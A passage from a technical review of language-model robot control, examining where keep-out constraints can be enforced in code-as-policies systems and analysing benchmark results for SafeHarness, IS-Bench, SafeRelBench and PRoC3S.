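The last program failed even to grasp the plug, apparently because it relied on simulated images and depth readings that were cleaner than the real ones. Each condition had only one development run, so repeating the experiment could change the exact ranking.

This approach gives people some chances to introduce constraints. They can include limits on the robot's actions in their written advice, the agent can check in simulation whether a path avoids an obstacle, and an engineer can read the frozen program before anyone relies on it. But the main result of *ACE-CaP-0* is again task success.

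### GPT-6 Astra on real robots

CaP-X tested models up to the generation of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI released the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and several groups have since tested it on robots. In many of these tests, the model chooses a few actions at a time instead of writing a program for the whole task, so the results reflect how well it controls robots more than how well it writes code.

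In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on 16 household tasks using real arms, with three trials per task and no demonstrations. It succeeded in 80.0% of trials on tasks that mainly required choosing a grip and aligning an object, such as hanging up a hat. On tasks that also required controlled force, such as opening and closing a drawer, it succeeded in 47.6%. It failed all 12 trials of the hardest tasks, which require the robot to change its contact with the object partway through, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. Success rates in matching simulations were 66.7%, 47.6% and 0%. Three trials are too few to say much about any single task, but success declined across the three groups both on real arms and in simulation.

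Success rates on RoboDojo, another set of manipulation tasks, depend heavily on the test conditions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports 81.9% success in simulation, where Astra could study demonstrations beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports 26.9% on the same benchmark. Raising the step limit roughly tripled success in the first evaluation, so extra attempts probably explain most of the gap.

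Real robots allow fewer such attempts. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested eight robot configurations and found that Astra could not just keep retrying, because of safety requirements, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time. Astra was good at picking things up from a table but had trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports a less favourable result on the real-robot version of RoboDojo, with one full success in 33 trials and partial credit in four others. The evaluators kept these trials from around a safety stop and never completed the official test, so they treat the figures as diagnostic.

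By comparison, Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 episodes (77%) in *ManipScope* (2026), which uses fixed starting conditions and appears to be simulated. These completion rates don't measure how often Astra hit something during an episode, which a later section covers.

*Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software* (Kuroki, Kawaharazuka and Tang, 2026) is the only paper that directly compares Astra controlling a robot itself with Astra writing the control program. In both roles, Astra had the same sensor data and the same ten demonstrations for each of four simulated kitchen tasks. When it controlled the robot itself, it succeeded in 51.7% of trials and needed about 53 model calls per attempt. Its first programs succeeded in 28.3% of trials. After Astra revised them using feedback from simulated runs, the selected programs succeeded in 64.2%, with no model calls during execution.

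Those programs depended on the simulator to label the object or part shown at every pixel. In a smaller experiment, removing these labels cut the success rate from 65% to 35%. A real camera doesn't provide them, so a robot has to rely on a vision model, which can make mistakes.

### How functions and scores limit what a robot can respect

As in 2022, a program can do only what its functions allow. CaP-X programs receive depth images, so in principle an agent could write its own check of the distance to a vase. It would have to come up with the check, write it correctly, and then find a path around the vase without a planning function. If engineers added a function that takes obstacles and returns a clear path, the agent would only have to supply the right obstacles.

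The score determines which programs survive. After several rounds of revision, Kuroki and colleagues keep the program with the highest success rate on a separate set of validation cases:

P* = the program P with the largest J(P)

Here J(P) is the share of cases in which P completes the task. Suppose one program completes eight cases out of ten and bumps a mug in every run, while another completes seven and never touches the mug. The rule selects the first program. The programs receive signals that show when the robot touches an external object, but J doesn't include these signals, so contact feedback alone doesn't make the agent select careful programs.

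Designers can include constraints in the score if they know which ones matter. Yu and colleagues do this in some of their tasks. One requires the robot to open and close a drawer without shifting the cabinet, and others limit damage to an orange or a piece of jelly. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of coding agents in general, lists evaluation beyond final task success as an open problem. Listing the constraints is hard for a household robot because the things it must leave undisturbed change with every room. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that, in a trial benchmark, Astra would concentrate on its current step and lose track of other changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open.

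## Where could a constraint be enforced, and why does the basic design enforce none?

Suppose a robot arm shares a workbench with a round, open tray, 16 cm across, that holds sterile samples. The user tells the robot to put a red block in a blue bowl on the far side of the tray, and adds "stay out of region R". R is the tray and all the space above it, because anything that passes over the samples could drip or shed dust onto them. A code-as-policies system could enforce this rule at six points: the instruction, the prompt, the program, the primitive, the motion planner and the motor controller.

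### From the sentence to the motors

The instruction states the rule R in words, and software can't check R until it is turned into a set of points. In *Don't Do That!*, Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025) write this step as a function φ that maps an instruction l to a forbidden region C = φ(l). The robot must then plan its route in X \ C, which is the space X it can move in with C removed. Code as Policies has no separate step that computes C. The instruction goes into the prompt as a comment, which makes some programs more likely than others but rules none out.

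The program can enforce the rule with a calculation. Python can work out whether a line crosses a circle, and the RoboCodeGen problems by Liang and colleagues included building a circle from a radius and a centre with Shapely, a geometry library. But nothing requires the program to do the calculation. The check before execution looks for dangerous Python commands, so it accepts a program that never refers to R.

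The program moves the arm by calling a primitive, which may give the model no way to pass on the rule, even if the model has interpreted it correctly. The call for this task is `put_first_on_second('red block', 'blue bowl')`. It has no argument for what to avoid, and if the model adds one, Python stops with an error.

The model could instead call a function that does not exist, say `put_first_on_second_avoiding`, and Code as Policies would prompt it to write that function. The new function would still have to move the block by calling `put_first_on_second`, so the block would follow the same path despite the function's name. The remaining workaround is for the program to put the block down beside the tray, pick it up again and then take it to the bowl, splitting the move into two legs. This works if the primitive moves in straight lines, but the prompt doesn't specify whether it does.

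Other primitives give the program more control over the route:

| Function | What the program supplies | How it could go around R |
|---|---|---|
| `put_first_on_second(obj_name, target)`, tabletop robot | An object and a destination | Put the object down beside R on the way |
| `draw(pts_2d)`, whiteboard robot | Every point on the route | Choose a route outside R |
| `goto_pos(pos_3d)`, kitchen robot | A destination | Split the trip into legs, though the robot's planner chooses the path of each leg |
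| `move_to_joints(joints)`, CaP-X | One set of joint angles | Split the movement into many small steps |

CaP-Agent0's skill library contains a function that helps with the last of these. It takes two positions and returns points at most 3 cm apart along the line between them. An agent could chain several such lines into a detour, but the function has no input for a region, so the agent has to choose the corners itself. Xu and colleagues found the same gap across later coding agents. The program decides the order of the skills, but each skill runs as a straight-line motion or a trained network, regardless of what is in the way.

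A motion planner is a more natural place to enforce the rule because it takes obstacles as input. The kitchen robot had one, and the tabletop demo did not. But a planner avoids only what is in its model of the scene, which normally contains only solid objects. Seffo and colleagues tested two standard planners in a simulated house, A*, which searches a grid for the shortest path, and RRT*, which grows a tree of randomly chosen points. The robot had to stay out of a security camera's view, avoid a hidden hole, keep out of a kitchen with an animal in it, and stay away from a hot fireplace. Both planners broke the rule in all four scenarios. The hole, for example, lay on the best path to the goal, and no solid object blocked the way.

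The researchers then had a language model write a Python function for each rule that returns true for forbidden points. Their software filled the forbidden regions with sampled points, which the planners treated as obstacles. The same planners then went around the hole and the fireplace, and reported that no permitted path existed in the other two scenarios. They could have followed the rules earlier if they had been given these regions. On the workbench, an ordinary planner that isn't given the forbidden region could likewise send the block 5 cm above the rim of the tray and correctly report a path without collisions.

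A collision checker also needs a list of objects the robot may touch, because a gripper can't pick up a block without touching it. *WBAG* (2026), a safety system for robots that run VLAs, doesn't count the objects that the task requires touching as obstacles. In its tests, the researchers specified which objects these were, but on a real robot some component has to work that out from the instruction.

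The motor controller turns target positions or speeds into movement. It is a strong place to enforce a rule because every movement goes through it. However, the CaP-X arm receives seven joint angles, which don't include any information about R. Ordinary limits on joint range, speed and force don't help either, because an arm can stay within all of them while passing through the empty space above the tray.

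A low-level controller can enforce a spatial rule if it has its own map. In *LLM-Based Agentic Exploration for Robot Navigation & Manipulation with Skill Orchestration* (2026), a mobile robot combines depth or ultrasonic readings into a grid of its surroundings, with a high penalty for cells near obstacles. The higher-level software supplies only a direction, such as left or straight on. A wall-avoidance controller then calculates speeds that move the robot in that direction at a safe distance from obstacles, without consulting the language model. While this controller is active, a bad choice of direction should not drive the robot into a wall that its sensors can detect. But the controller would drive across a patch of wet floor, because wet and dry floor give the same range readings.

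In the basic design, then, the layers that directly control the arm never receive the rule.

### The keep-out region in metres

Seen from above, R is a disc with its centre at (0.30, 0.22) and a radius of 0.08 m. The gripper must travel from (0.10, 0.20) to (0.50, 0.20). Both points are about 0.20 m from the centre, so a check of only those points would pass. The straight line between them passes within 0.02 m of the centre, and about 0.155 m of its 0.40 m length lies inside R.

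Suppose the program sends the gripper through a waypoint at (0.30, 0.10) instead. The first leg goes 0.20 to the right and 0.10 down. From the start, the centre of R is 0.20 to the right and 0.02 up. The closest distance between the leg and the centre is therefore

|0.20 × 0.02 − (−0.10) × 0.20| / √(0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.024 / 0.224 = 0.107 m

The second leg is a mirror image of the first and gives the same result. Since 0.107 is more than 0.08, the line stays out of R.

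But the gripper has width. If it fits in a disc of radius 0.03 m, its centre must stay at least 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11 m from the centre of R, so this route is 3 mm too close. Moving the waypoint to (0.30, 0.08) increases the closest distance to 0.120 m, which is enough. Once the gripper picks up an object, the two together need a disc of radius 0.05 m. The required distance rises to 0.13 m, so the gripper can't safely carry the object back along the same route.

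| Route | Closest distance to centre of R | Line only (0.08 needed) | Empty gripper (0.11 needed) | Loaded gripper (0.13 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.020 m | Enters R | Enters R | Enters R |
| Via (0.30, 0.10) | 0.107 m | Clear | Enters R | Enters R |
| Via (0.30, 0.08) | 0.120 m | Clear | Clear | Enters R |
| Via (0.30, 0.05) | 0.136 m | Clear | Clear | Clear |

A program that tests only the waypoints can approve a route that enters R. The waypoint (0.30, 0.10) is 0.12 m from the centre, which is far enough for the empty gripper, but the gripper would cut into R partway along each leg. The planners in *Don't Do That!* similarly test each point in the search against the imaginary obstacles, using the robot's radius, but don't test the lines between points. A local planner then steers the robot from one waypoint to the next. If the search points are close together, the error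 is small. But a local planner that works only from sensor readings may still cut a corner through a region that its sensors show as empty.

With Shapely, the correct check takes a few lines:

```
from shapely.geometry import LineString, Point

centre = Point(0.30, 0.22)
region_radius = 0.08
load_radius = 0.03

route = [(0.10, 0.20), (0.30, 0.08), (0.50, 0.20)]
clearance = LineString(route).distance(centre)

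if clearance > region_radius + load_radius:
    move_along(route)
else:
    say('That route enters the keep-out region.')
```

`LineString` joins the waypoints into a path, and `distance` finds the closest approach anywhere along the path. With these numbers, the clearance is 0.120 m and the arm moves. If `load_radius` were 0.05 instead, the arm wouldn't move. The program doesn't search for a better route, which would require a loop over possible waypoints or a motion planner. `move_along` stands for a waypoint-following primitive, which the tabletop robot lacks. In Code as Policies, the engineers would also have to load Shapely in advance, because the system rejects generated programs that contain import statements.

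### What the check depends on

This program keeps the robot out of R only under several conditions:

- The model writes the check, and writes it correctly.
- The program has the true position and size of R.
- It has the width of the gripper and of whatever the gripper is carrying.
- It can call a primitive that accepts waypoints and follows them closely.
- It repeats the check when the scene or the load changes.

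Experiments often assume that the position of R is known. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) takes obstacle positions from the simulator so that its results measure the control method and not the vision system. Seffo and colleagues put the fireplace's coordinates and heat output into the prompt. Positions estimated from a camera are less exact. The route through (0.30, 0.08) leaves the empty gripper only 1 cm to spare. If the true centre of R is (0.30, 0.20), 2 cm from where the program places it, the same route passes within 0.103 m of that centre and the gripper enters R, even though the program has calculated that it won't. Engineers can add a safety margin for such errors, but a larger margin rules out more routes, and on a crowded bench it may rule out all of them.

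The width is hard to reduce to a single number because the carried object and the rest of the arm can also hit things. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance* represents the gripper as an ellipsoid of matching size, and AEGIS, an earlier safety layer for VLAs, also encloses only the end of the arm in an ellipsoid. A long spoon in the gripper can stick out of such a shape, so *WBAG* includes the whole robot and adds the shape of the carried object. *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* (2026) covers every link with spheres and measures the clearance of each one. It contrasts this with a related method, OmniGuide, which tests one point at the end of the arm and four around the wrist, and so can miss a collision at the elbow. The disc in the worked example has the same weakness. If the arm's base is on the far side of the tray, at (0.30, 0.60), the forearm may hang over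 the samples while the gripper follows a clear route.

Because picking up the block changes the load, Xu and colleagues plan a new route for each phase of the task. A program that sets `load_radius` once at the top would use the wrong value either on the way to the block or on the way to the bowl. The scene can also change after the check. If somebody slides the tray 5 cm towards the arm while the arm is moving, the program above continues on the old route. To respond, it would have to move the arm in short steps, locating the tray and recalculating before each one, and the camera would need a view of the tray that the arm didn't block.

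Even when a program contains the right kind of calculation, the calculation may be wrong. *RoboInspector* (2025) examined unreliable programs that language models had written for robot arms. Some could not run, some put the steps in an unreasonable order, and others commanded movements beyond the robot's physical limits. A faulty keep-out check may be harder to notice than these errors because the program still runs normally and the block still arrives in the bowl.

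### Is it true that these systems lack constraint handling?

Curtis and colleagues write that Code as Policies "does not properly handle" kinematic, collision or dynamic constraints. That fairly describes what the system guarantees, but generated programs can still take constraints into account. The kitchen robot's instructions in 2022 included driving in a 3-by-2-metre rectangle around an office chair and following the convex hull of several chairs, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. A program that can calculate these routes can also calculate one around a keep-out region.

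A system can express a constraint without enforcing it. It can express the constraint if at least one program it would run calculates how to respect the constraint and does so. Enforcement is the built-in handling defined earlier, which has to hold for every program.

A program for the whiteboard robot can express the rule "stay out of R" by passing `draw` a list of points that goes around R. But `draw` would also follow a list that goes through R, so nothing enforces the rule. For the tabletop robot, a program can express the rule only through an awkward workaround, putting the block down on the way. A more capable language model would write the check more often and with fewer mistakes, which might be enough for a low-stakes rule, but neither robot would enforce the rule any better.

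Fu and colleagues describe a tabletop task in which CaP-Agent0, without being told to, wrote a program that favored grasps approaching the object from above. The program went through the 20 best-scoring grasps and took the first whose approach direction had a vertical component below −0.5. If none qualified, it printed a warning and used the best-scoring grasp anyway. This is sensible for picking up an object, because a sideways grasp may still succeed. In a keep-out check, the same pattern would send the arm through the keep-out region R whenever the program found no clear route. The threshold was also looser than the comment beside it, "At least 60 degrees downward tilt", because a vertical component of −0.5 is only 30 degrees below the horizontal.

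Engineers could add a primitive that takes a route and a list of regions and refuses the route if it enters any of them. This would make the rule much easier to express, and a capable model would probably use the primitive often. But the primitive would not enforce the rule as long as the program could also call `move_to_joints`, which moves the arm without checking anything. To enforce the rule, engineers have to put the check in every function that moves the robot, or in a layer beneath all of them. They also have to store R where the program can't change it, since a program that supplies its own list of regions can supply an empty one.

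*Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025) raises a similar issue for groups of robots that ask a language model for new code when they get stuck. Their safety rules are simple distance limits in the code, such as steering away from any obstacle closer than a set distance. For more complicated safety requirements, the paper suggests separating fixed code more strictly from code that can be updated.

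A check inside the primitive doesn't need the missing third argument. An engineer could store the tray's position in the robot's software and rewrite `put_first_on_second` to plan around the tray or refuse to move. The model would make the same two-argument call as before, and the arm would stay out of R as far as the stored position and the geometry were accurate. This suits a tray that stays in the same place for months. It helps less when a user points out a new tray and expects the robot to avoid it from then on, because some component must first turn the remark into coordinates. If a language model does this, as in *Don't Do That!*, the planner will reliably avoid the region the model describes, even if it is the wrong one.

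## Does it work to write the constraint in the prompt?

A prompt can't enforce a constraint, but for many rules it would be enough if a capable model complied nearly every time. Xu and colleagues used SafeHarness to test this. They told a coding agent to complete a task without touching an obstacle, then counted the runs in which the obstacle moved. GPT-6 Astra, with access to stored skills, moved it in about two-thirds of runs. After the researchers added software that checks each route before the arm moves, the share fell to 8%.

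Xu and colleagues conclude that the agent's planning never prioritizes the constraint. Their data suggest that the stored skills are at least as much a cause, because Astra moved the obstacle far less often without them. Other researchers have varied the wording of safety instructions and found that a precise rule can help a great deal, at least when obeying it requires a different step rather than a different path.

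### The SafeHarness experiment

The experiment uses SafeLIBERO, the benchmark with the one-millimetre rule for obstacles. Each of its 16 tasks has two versions, with the obstacle either beside the target object (Level I) or on the arm's natural path (Level II). A collision doesn't end the episode.

In *VLSA*, each of the 32 scenes has 50 episodes with different object positions, or 1,600 in total. Xu and colleagues ran ten episodes per scene, which gives 320 for each condition. They tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in three arrangements:

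- **Model alone.** The language model directs the arm itself, without extra tools, stored skills or memory.
- **With skills.** The agent also has a memory of skills for these tasks and a frozen VLA that it can call, as in Harness VLA.
- **With checks.** The agent has the same skills and VLA, plus SafeHarness's route check and a rule for choosing how to make contact.

Xu and colleagues claim too much when they write in the SafeHarness paper that nobody had asked whether robot coding agents are safe. Other researchers tested Code as Policies with explicit constraints in 2023, as a later section describes, and the paper lists RoboCodeX, a 2024 system that writes robot code with safety constraints. The paper's narrower claim, that SafeHarness is the first such agent scored on a manipulation benchmark that counts collisions, is more plausible, since evaluations such as CaP-X reported only whether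 the robot completed the task.

### How SafeHarness checks a movement

SafeHarness divides a task into phases at the points where the gripper picks something up or puts it down. Each phase has a route through free space and a contact at the end. The system handles the route as follows:

1. An image-segmentation model, SAM 3, finds the target and the obstacle and draws a box around each.
2. The language model proposes a route as a series of waypoints that ends at the target and avoids the obstacle's box.
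3. Software outside the language model checks the route. If the route comes too close to the obstacle, the software rejects it and the model proposes another.
4. The arm follows the approved route, and the software repeats the check before each segment.
5. If the arm gets closer to the obstacle than planned, or stalls more than 3 cm short of a waypoint, it stops and the model plans a new route from there.

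The software rejects a route if the gripper, or the object it is carrying, would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. Read literally, this rule would exclude most routes to a target right beside the obstacle, so the gripper can presumably come within 12 cm if it stays high enough.

A route ends just above the target. From there the gripper has to open, descend and close, and the route check doesn't cover this movement. If the gripper's footprint at the point of contact would come within 2 cm of the obstacle, a separate rule makes the gripper approach from the clear direction farthest from the obstacle. If no direction is clear, it turns so that its fingers open along the side of the obstacle, and lowers any object it is carrying straight down. The VLA takes over only when the gripper is within 3 cm of the target.

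The route check is built-in constraint handling, as defined earlier, because it rejects any bad route the model proposes. Protection is weaker over the last few centimetres, where SafeHarness chooses where and from which side the gripper makes contact, but a trained network performs the movement.

In one of the paper's examples, the robot has to put a carton of orange juice in a basket without hitting a wine bottle. The agent with skills mentioned the bottle in its written reasoning, then took the shortest path to the juice at grasping height, which went through the bottle. With the checks, the arm went around the bottle to reach the juice, then directly to the basket because the bottle was no longer in the way.

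### Results in simulation

| Model | Arrangement | Task success | Collision avoidance | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Model alone | 31.3% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | With skills | 56.2% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | With checks | 78.8% | 86.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Model alone | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | With skills | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | With checks | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

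Skills helped both models complete more tasks but made collisions more common, especially for Astra. The checks improved all three measures. They probably raised task success partly because they help with navigation in general. An agent that has boxes around the objects, a planned route and a way to recover when the arm gets stuck should complete more tasks even if collisions don't matter.

Xu and colleagues also compare SafeHarness with AEGIS, the safety filter from *VLSA*, which adjusts a VLA's movements as it runs. They report 67.5% task success and 68.9% collision avoidance for AEGIS, but no safe success rate. In *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), another group measured AEGIS at 62.8% task success, 64.7% collision avoidance and 47.2% safe success. SafeHarness with Astra had a safe success rate about 31 points higher, but the two figures come from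 different experiments.

The obstacles in these tests stand still unless the robot hits them. On tasks with two parts, SafeHarness measures the obstacle's box once and reuses it for the second part, so its results may not carry over to a room where people move things. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and tested a filter that records the obstacle's position only at the start of an episode. On average, the robot touched an obstacle in 18% of runs at Level I and 24% at Level II, but in 71% when the obstacle moved. SafeHarness works differently, but old measurements could also cause it to hit obstacles that have moved.

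### Trials on a real arm

Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, but not Astra, on a six-joint PiPER-X research arm. The robot had to put a white can or a Coke bottle on a plate, with one obstacle beside the object and another on the way to the plate. Each task had 20 trials.

| System | Can: task success | Can: collision avoidance | Bottle: task success | Bottle: collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
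| π0.5, a VLA | 20% | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 agent without checks | 30% | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 agent with checks | 70% | 85% | 60% | 80% |

The GPT-5.5 agent without checks varied its route and retried after failures, but it still hit obstacles in more than half of its trials. The VLA moved much the same way regardless of where the obstacles were.

The paper gives no safe success rates for these trials, but a range for each can be worked out from its other figures. On average across both tasks, the agent with checks completed the task without a collision in 47.5% to 65% of trials. The agent without checks did so in at most 27.5%. These ranges don't overlap, so the checks improved safe success on the real arm too, though the size of the improvement is uncertain with 40 trials per system.

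### Does the agent neglect the constraint?

Xu and colleagues argue that the problem lies in planning, where they believe the agent treats completing the task as its only real objective. They rule out a failure to recognize the obstacle, because the agent's written reasoning mentions it, and a missing instruction, because the prompt forbids touching it.

Dividing safe success by task success gives the share of completed runs that were safe. For Astra, this share was 90% with the model alone, 38% with skills and 96% with checks. For GPT-5.5, it was 71%, 56% and 93%. Astra's high share with the model alone suggests that it did not generally neglect the rule.

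The 90% figure may overstate how well Astra avoided the obstacle, however, because the runs it completed without skills may have been the easier ones. Converting the percentages back into runs shows that Astra without skills completed 110 of its 320 runs and moved the obstacle in only 11 of those. It also moved the obstacle in 109 of the 210 runs it failed. Some of those runs may have failed because of the collision, for example if a fallen bottle blocked the target. So Astra was not especially careful overall, but it seldom moved the obstacle in the runs it completed.

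The difficulty of the runs can't explain the whole drop, because Xu and colleagues used the same scenes and random seeds in each arrangement. The table shows completed runs out of 160 at each level, with the number of safe ones in brackets:

| Model | Arrangement | Level I, obstacle beside target | Level II, obstacle on path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Model alone | 69 (41) | 31 (30) |
| GPT-5.5 | With skills | 71 (21) | 109 (79) |
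| GPT-5.5 | With checks | 138 (128) | 114 (106) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Model alone | 59 (49) | 51 (50) |
| GPT-6 Astra | With skills | 91 (19) | 69 (41) |
| GPT-6 Astra | With checks | 144 (134) | 116 (116) |

Astra's safe completions fell from 99 to 60 once it had the skills, so the skills did more than add some harder, less safe runs to the ones it could already complete. In at least 39 starting situations that Astra had handled safely by itself, it either failed or moved the obstacle when it had the skills. GPT-5.5's safe completions also fell at Level I, by roughly half. At Level II they rose from 30 to 79, so skills don't always make an agent less safe.

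### Why would skills make the robot less safe?

Xu and colleagues suggest that the drop at Level I comes from the agent's stored skills, which were acquired in scenes without obstacles. When a stored skill matches the current subtask, the agent replays it without adapting it to the rule. Stored skills rarely cover carrying an object across the table, so the agent has to plan that movement itself, and the rule then influences the plan more.

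This explanation also concerns the interface, the functions and skills through which the model acts. As with Harness VLA, a rule given to the agent doesn't change how the VLA moves. Results from Park and colleagues suggest that this matters near the target. They ran π0.5 at Level I with no language model planning for it and no safety filter. On average it completed 55% of runs, touched an obstacle in 88%, and completed 11.5% without touching one. Astra with skills completed 57%, moved the obstacle in 81%, and had a safe success rate of 12%. The comparison is rough because Park and colleagues count any contact, while Xu and colleagues count a shift of more than one millimetre. The VLA inside the agent may also differ from the one Park and colleagues ran. Still, at Level I the agent was hardly safer than a VLA acting alone.

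At Level II, π0.5 touched an obstacle in 77% of runs. The agents with skills moved one in 31% of runs with GPT-5.5 and 51% with Astra, so the language model's planning probably helped at this level.

The VLA's final approach can't be the whole explanation, though. Xu and colleagues tested their two additions separately. Astra's collision avoidance at Level I rose from 19% to 45% with only the contact rule, to 73% with only the route check, and to 93% with both. Many of the collisions therefore happened on the way to or from the target. Xu and colleagues attribute this to tall objects, such as wine bottles, sweeping through the space around them as soon as the gripper lifts them.

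Replaying skills also doesn't explain what happened to Astra at Level II. Its collision avoidance there fell from 74% to 49% when it got the skills, although they seldom cover that part of the task. Xu and colleagues note that a model without skills often fails before it reaches the obstacle, which inflates its collision avoidance score. But skills helped GPT-5.5 get much further at Level II, and its collision avoidance rose from 57% to 69%. The published results don't explain why the two models differ.

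Xu and colleagues also suggest that the model has no notion of a path that clears an obstacle, or of replanning when a path becomes impossible. Astra's results without skills are evidence against the first claim. At Level II the obstacle stands on the natural path, yet it stayed in place in 50 of the 51 runs that Astra completed alone, so Astra could evidently find a clear path in some scenes. It is harder to tell whether Astra lacks a notion of replanning, because the route check comes with object boxes, waypoints and replanning, and no condition removes only the replanning.

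Finally, Xu and colleagues suggest that the rule has less effect as the conversation grows. An episode can take hundreds of steps, and each one adds text or images, so the rule may be tens of thousands of tokens back by the time the arm nears the obstacle. Earlier research found that language models use material that far back less reliably. SafeHarness avoids the problem by storing the obstacle's box outside the conversation. But Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation by varying the length of the conversation or repeating the rule before each movement. They also report that the agent restated the rule and then broke it, so in those runs it had not simply lost track of the rule.

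The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the checks and the combined effect of the stored skills and the VLA. It doesn't separate the effect of replaying skills from that of handing control to the VLA, and it doesn't test fading. Recording new skills in cluttered scenes might help, but Xu and colleagues cite a result from another benchmark, LIBERO-Safety, in which training on ten times as many collision-free demonstrations lowered the collision rate by less than three percentage points.

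### What happens when researchers change the wording?

Every SafeHarness condition includes the rule against touching the obstacle, so the experiment can't show how much the rule helped. Xu and colleagues cite two other benchmarks to support the claim that a safety requirement in the prompt doesn't change behaviour, but the results of both are more favourable to prompting than that claim suggests.

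*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. At each step, the agent looks at images of the room and picks one of 18 actions, such as opening a cabinet or putting one object on another. The simulator checks each safety condition at the moment it matters, so wiping a dirty plate only after putting an apple on it counts as a violation.

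The researchers used three kinds of safety instruction. One was a general reminder to consider hazards. Another told the agent to identify the risks first and include steps to reduce them in its plan. The last gave the agent the exact conditions it had to meet, such as turning off the stove after use. The table gives task success followed by safe success for five of the models:

| Model | General reminder | Identify risks first | Exact conditions |
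|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% / 33.8% | 53.8% / 33.8% | 76.3% / 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% / 42.5% | 75.0% / 52.5% | 66.3% / 58.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% / 38.8% | 56.3% / 33.8% | 83.8% / 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.5% / 27.3% | 49.1% / 29.8% | 57.1% / 45.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.5% / 22.5% | 22.5% / 13.8% | 30.0% / 15.0% |

Writing the exact safety conditions in the prompt doubled the rate at which GPT-4o completed tasks safely, and the share of its completed runs that were safe rose from about 42% to 89%. Asking the agent to identify risks first worked less well. It raised the share of safety conditions that agents met by 9.3 percentage points on average, but lowered task success by 9.4 points. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of these agents is failing to notice risks, because the better models could usually plan around a risk once someone had described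 it.

This is nearly the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found, but the two kinds of rule make very different demands. In *IS-Bench*, the agent can satisfy a rule by adding an action or changing the order of two actions, and the simulator carries out each action as a ready-made skill. To keep a gripper away from a bottle, an agent has to work out distances and then find a function that will follow its chosen path. The scenarios in *IS-Bench* also contain little about collisions. When Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list household safety principles for the benchmark, they told it to leave out risks that affect only the robot, such as collisions. Every condition included at least a general reminder, so the results measure the benefit of a more precise instruction, not the benefit of having any instruction.

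The other benchmark concerns rules about order that depend on how objects are arranged. For instance, a robot should take a vase off a stack of books before it moves the books. *SafeRelBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 248 such tasks, with a standard prompt that already asked for special emphasis on safety. GPT-5.4 did best, with 73% task success and 40% safe success, averaged over three kinds of arrangement.

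Yang and colleagues tried two stronger prompts on the 72 cases in which one object supports another. One gave safety tips for the particular scene and required the model to reason about prevention. The other also told the model to turn each relevant tip into an action or a warning. Some models completed more tasks safely with the stronger prompts, while others became safer but completed fewer tasks. They conclude that adding more safety text to the prompt doesn't solve the problem.

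Xu and colleagues also argue that a stronger planner doesn't close the gap between knowing a rule and following it. In their own experiment, Astra with skills had a lower safe success rate than GPT-5.5 with skills, but this compares only two models. For broader support they cite *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Across 18 open models, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share that avoided danger, workable or not, stayed between 38% and 57%. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately withheld the danger rules, so the models had to infer them from the situation. The results show that better planning doesn't reliably help a model notice an unstated constraint, but they don't test whether it helps a model obey a stated one. When Lu and colleagues gave models the exact conditions, GPT-4o's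 safe success rate doubled, while that of the smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 22.5% to 15%.

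## Can the program be planned so that it satisfies the constraints?

A solver is more reliable than a language model at calculating a route that keeps a gripper 11 cm from the centre of a tray. Since 2023, several groups have therefore had the language model write part of a planning problem as code, such as the order of the steps or a formula for what to avoid, while a solver finds the positions or the route. The survey *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) places these systems between reasoning about a task and moving the arm, because the model's output describes the conditions a good motion must satisfy and a planner works out the motion. In SafeHarness, by contrast, the model proposes each route itself and the software only accepts or rejects it.

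Planning a program to satisfy constraints works well when someone has already turned the constraints into code or a map, provided the software represents the scene accurately. The systems differ in who writes the constraint and in whether the solver must satisfy it or is only penalized for violating it.

### PRoC3S leaves the numbers open

When Code as Policies writes a program, the program fixes every position, and nothing checks whether the arm can get there without hitting something. PRoC3S, the system that Curtis and colleagues built in response to this weakness, has the model leave some of the numbers blank:

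1. The language model writes a function that produces a plan from a few open parameters, and a second function that gives a range for each parameter.
2. Software draws random values from those ranges, completes the plan and runs it in a physics simulator.
3. Constraint checkers examine the simulated run. The robot receives the first plan that violates nothing.
4. If every sample fails, the software tells the model which two violations were most common, and at which skill and step they occurred. The model then writes a new plan, up to five times.

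The checkers test reach, collisions, grasps and placements. The model's prompt describes the objects and skills but none of these constraints, so the model gets feedback about a constraint only after its plan violates it. Because the model doesn't write the checks, it can't omit one or write one incorrectly.

No software tests whether a plan does what the user asked, so a plan that left the arm where it was would pass all four checkers. The prompt only includes an instruction that the model's function should achieve the goal for every value in the ranges.

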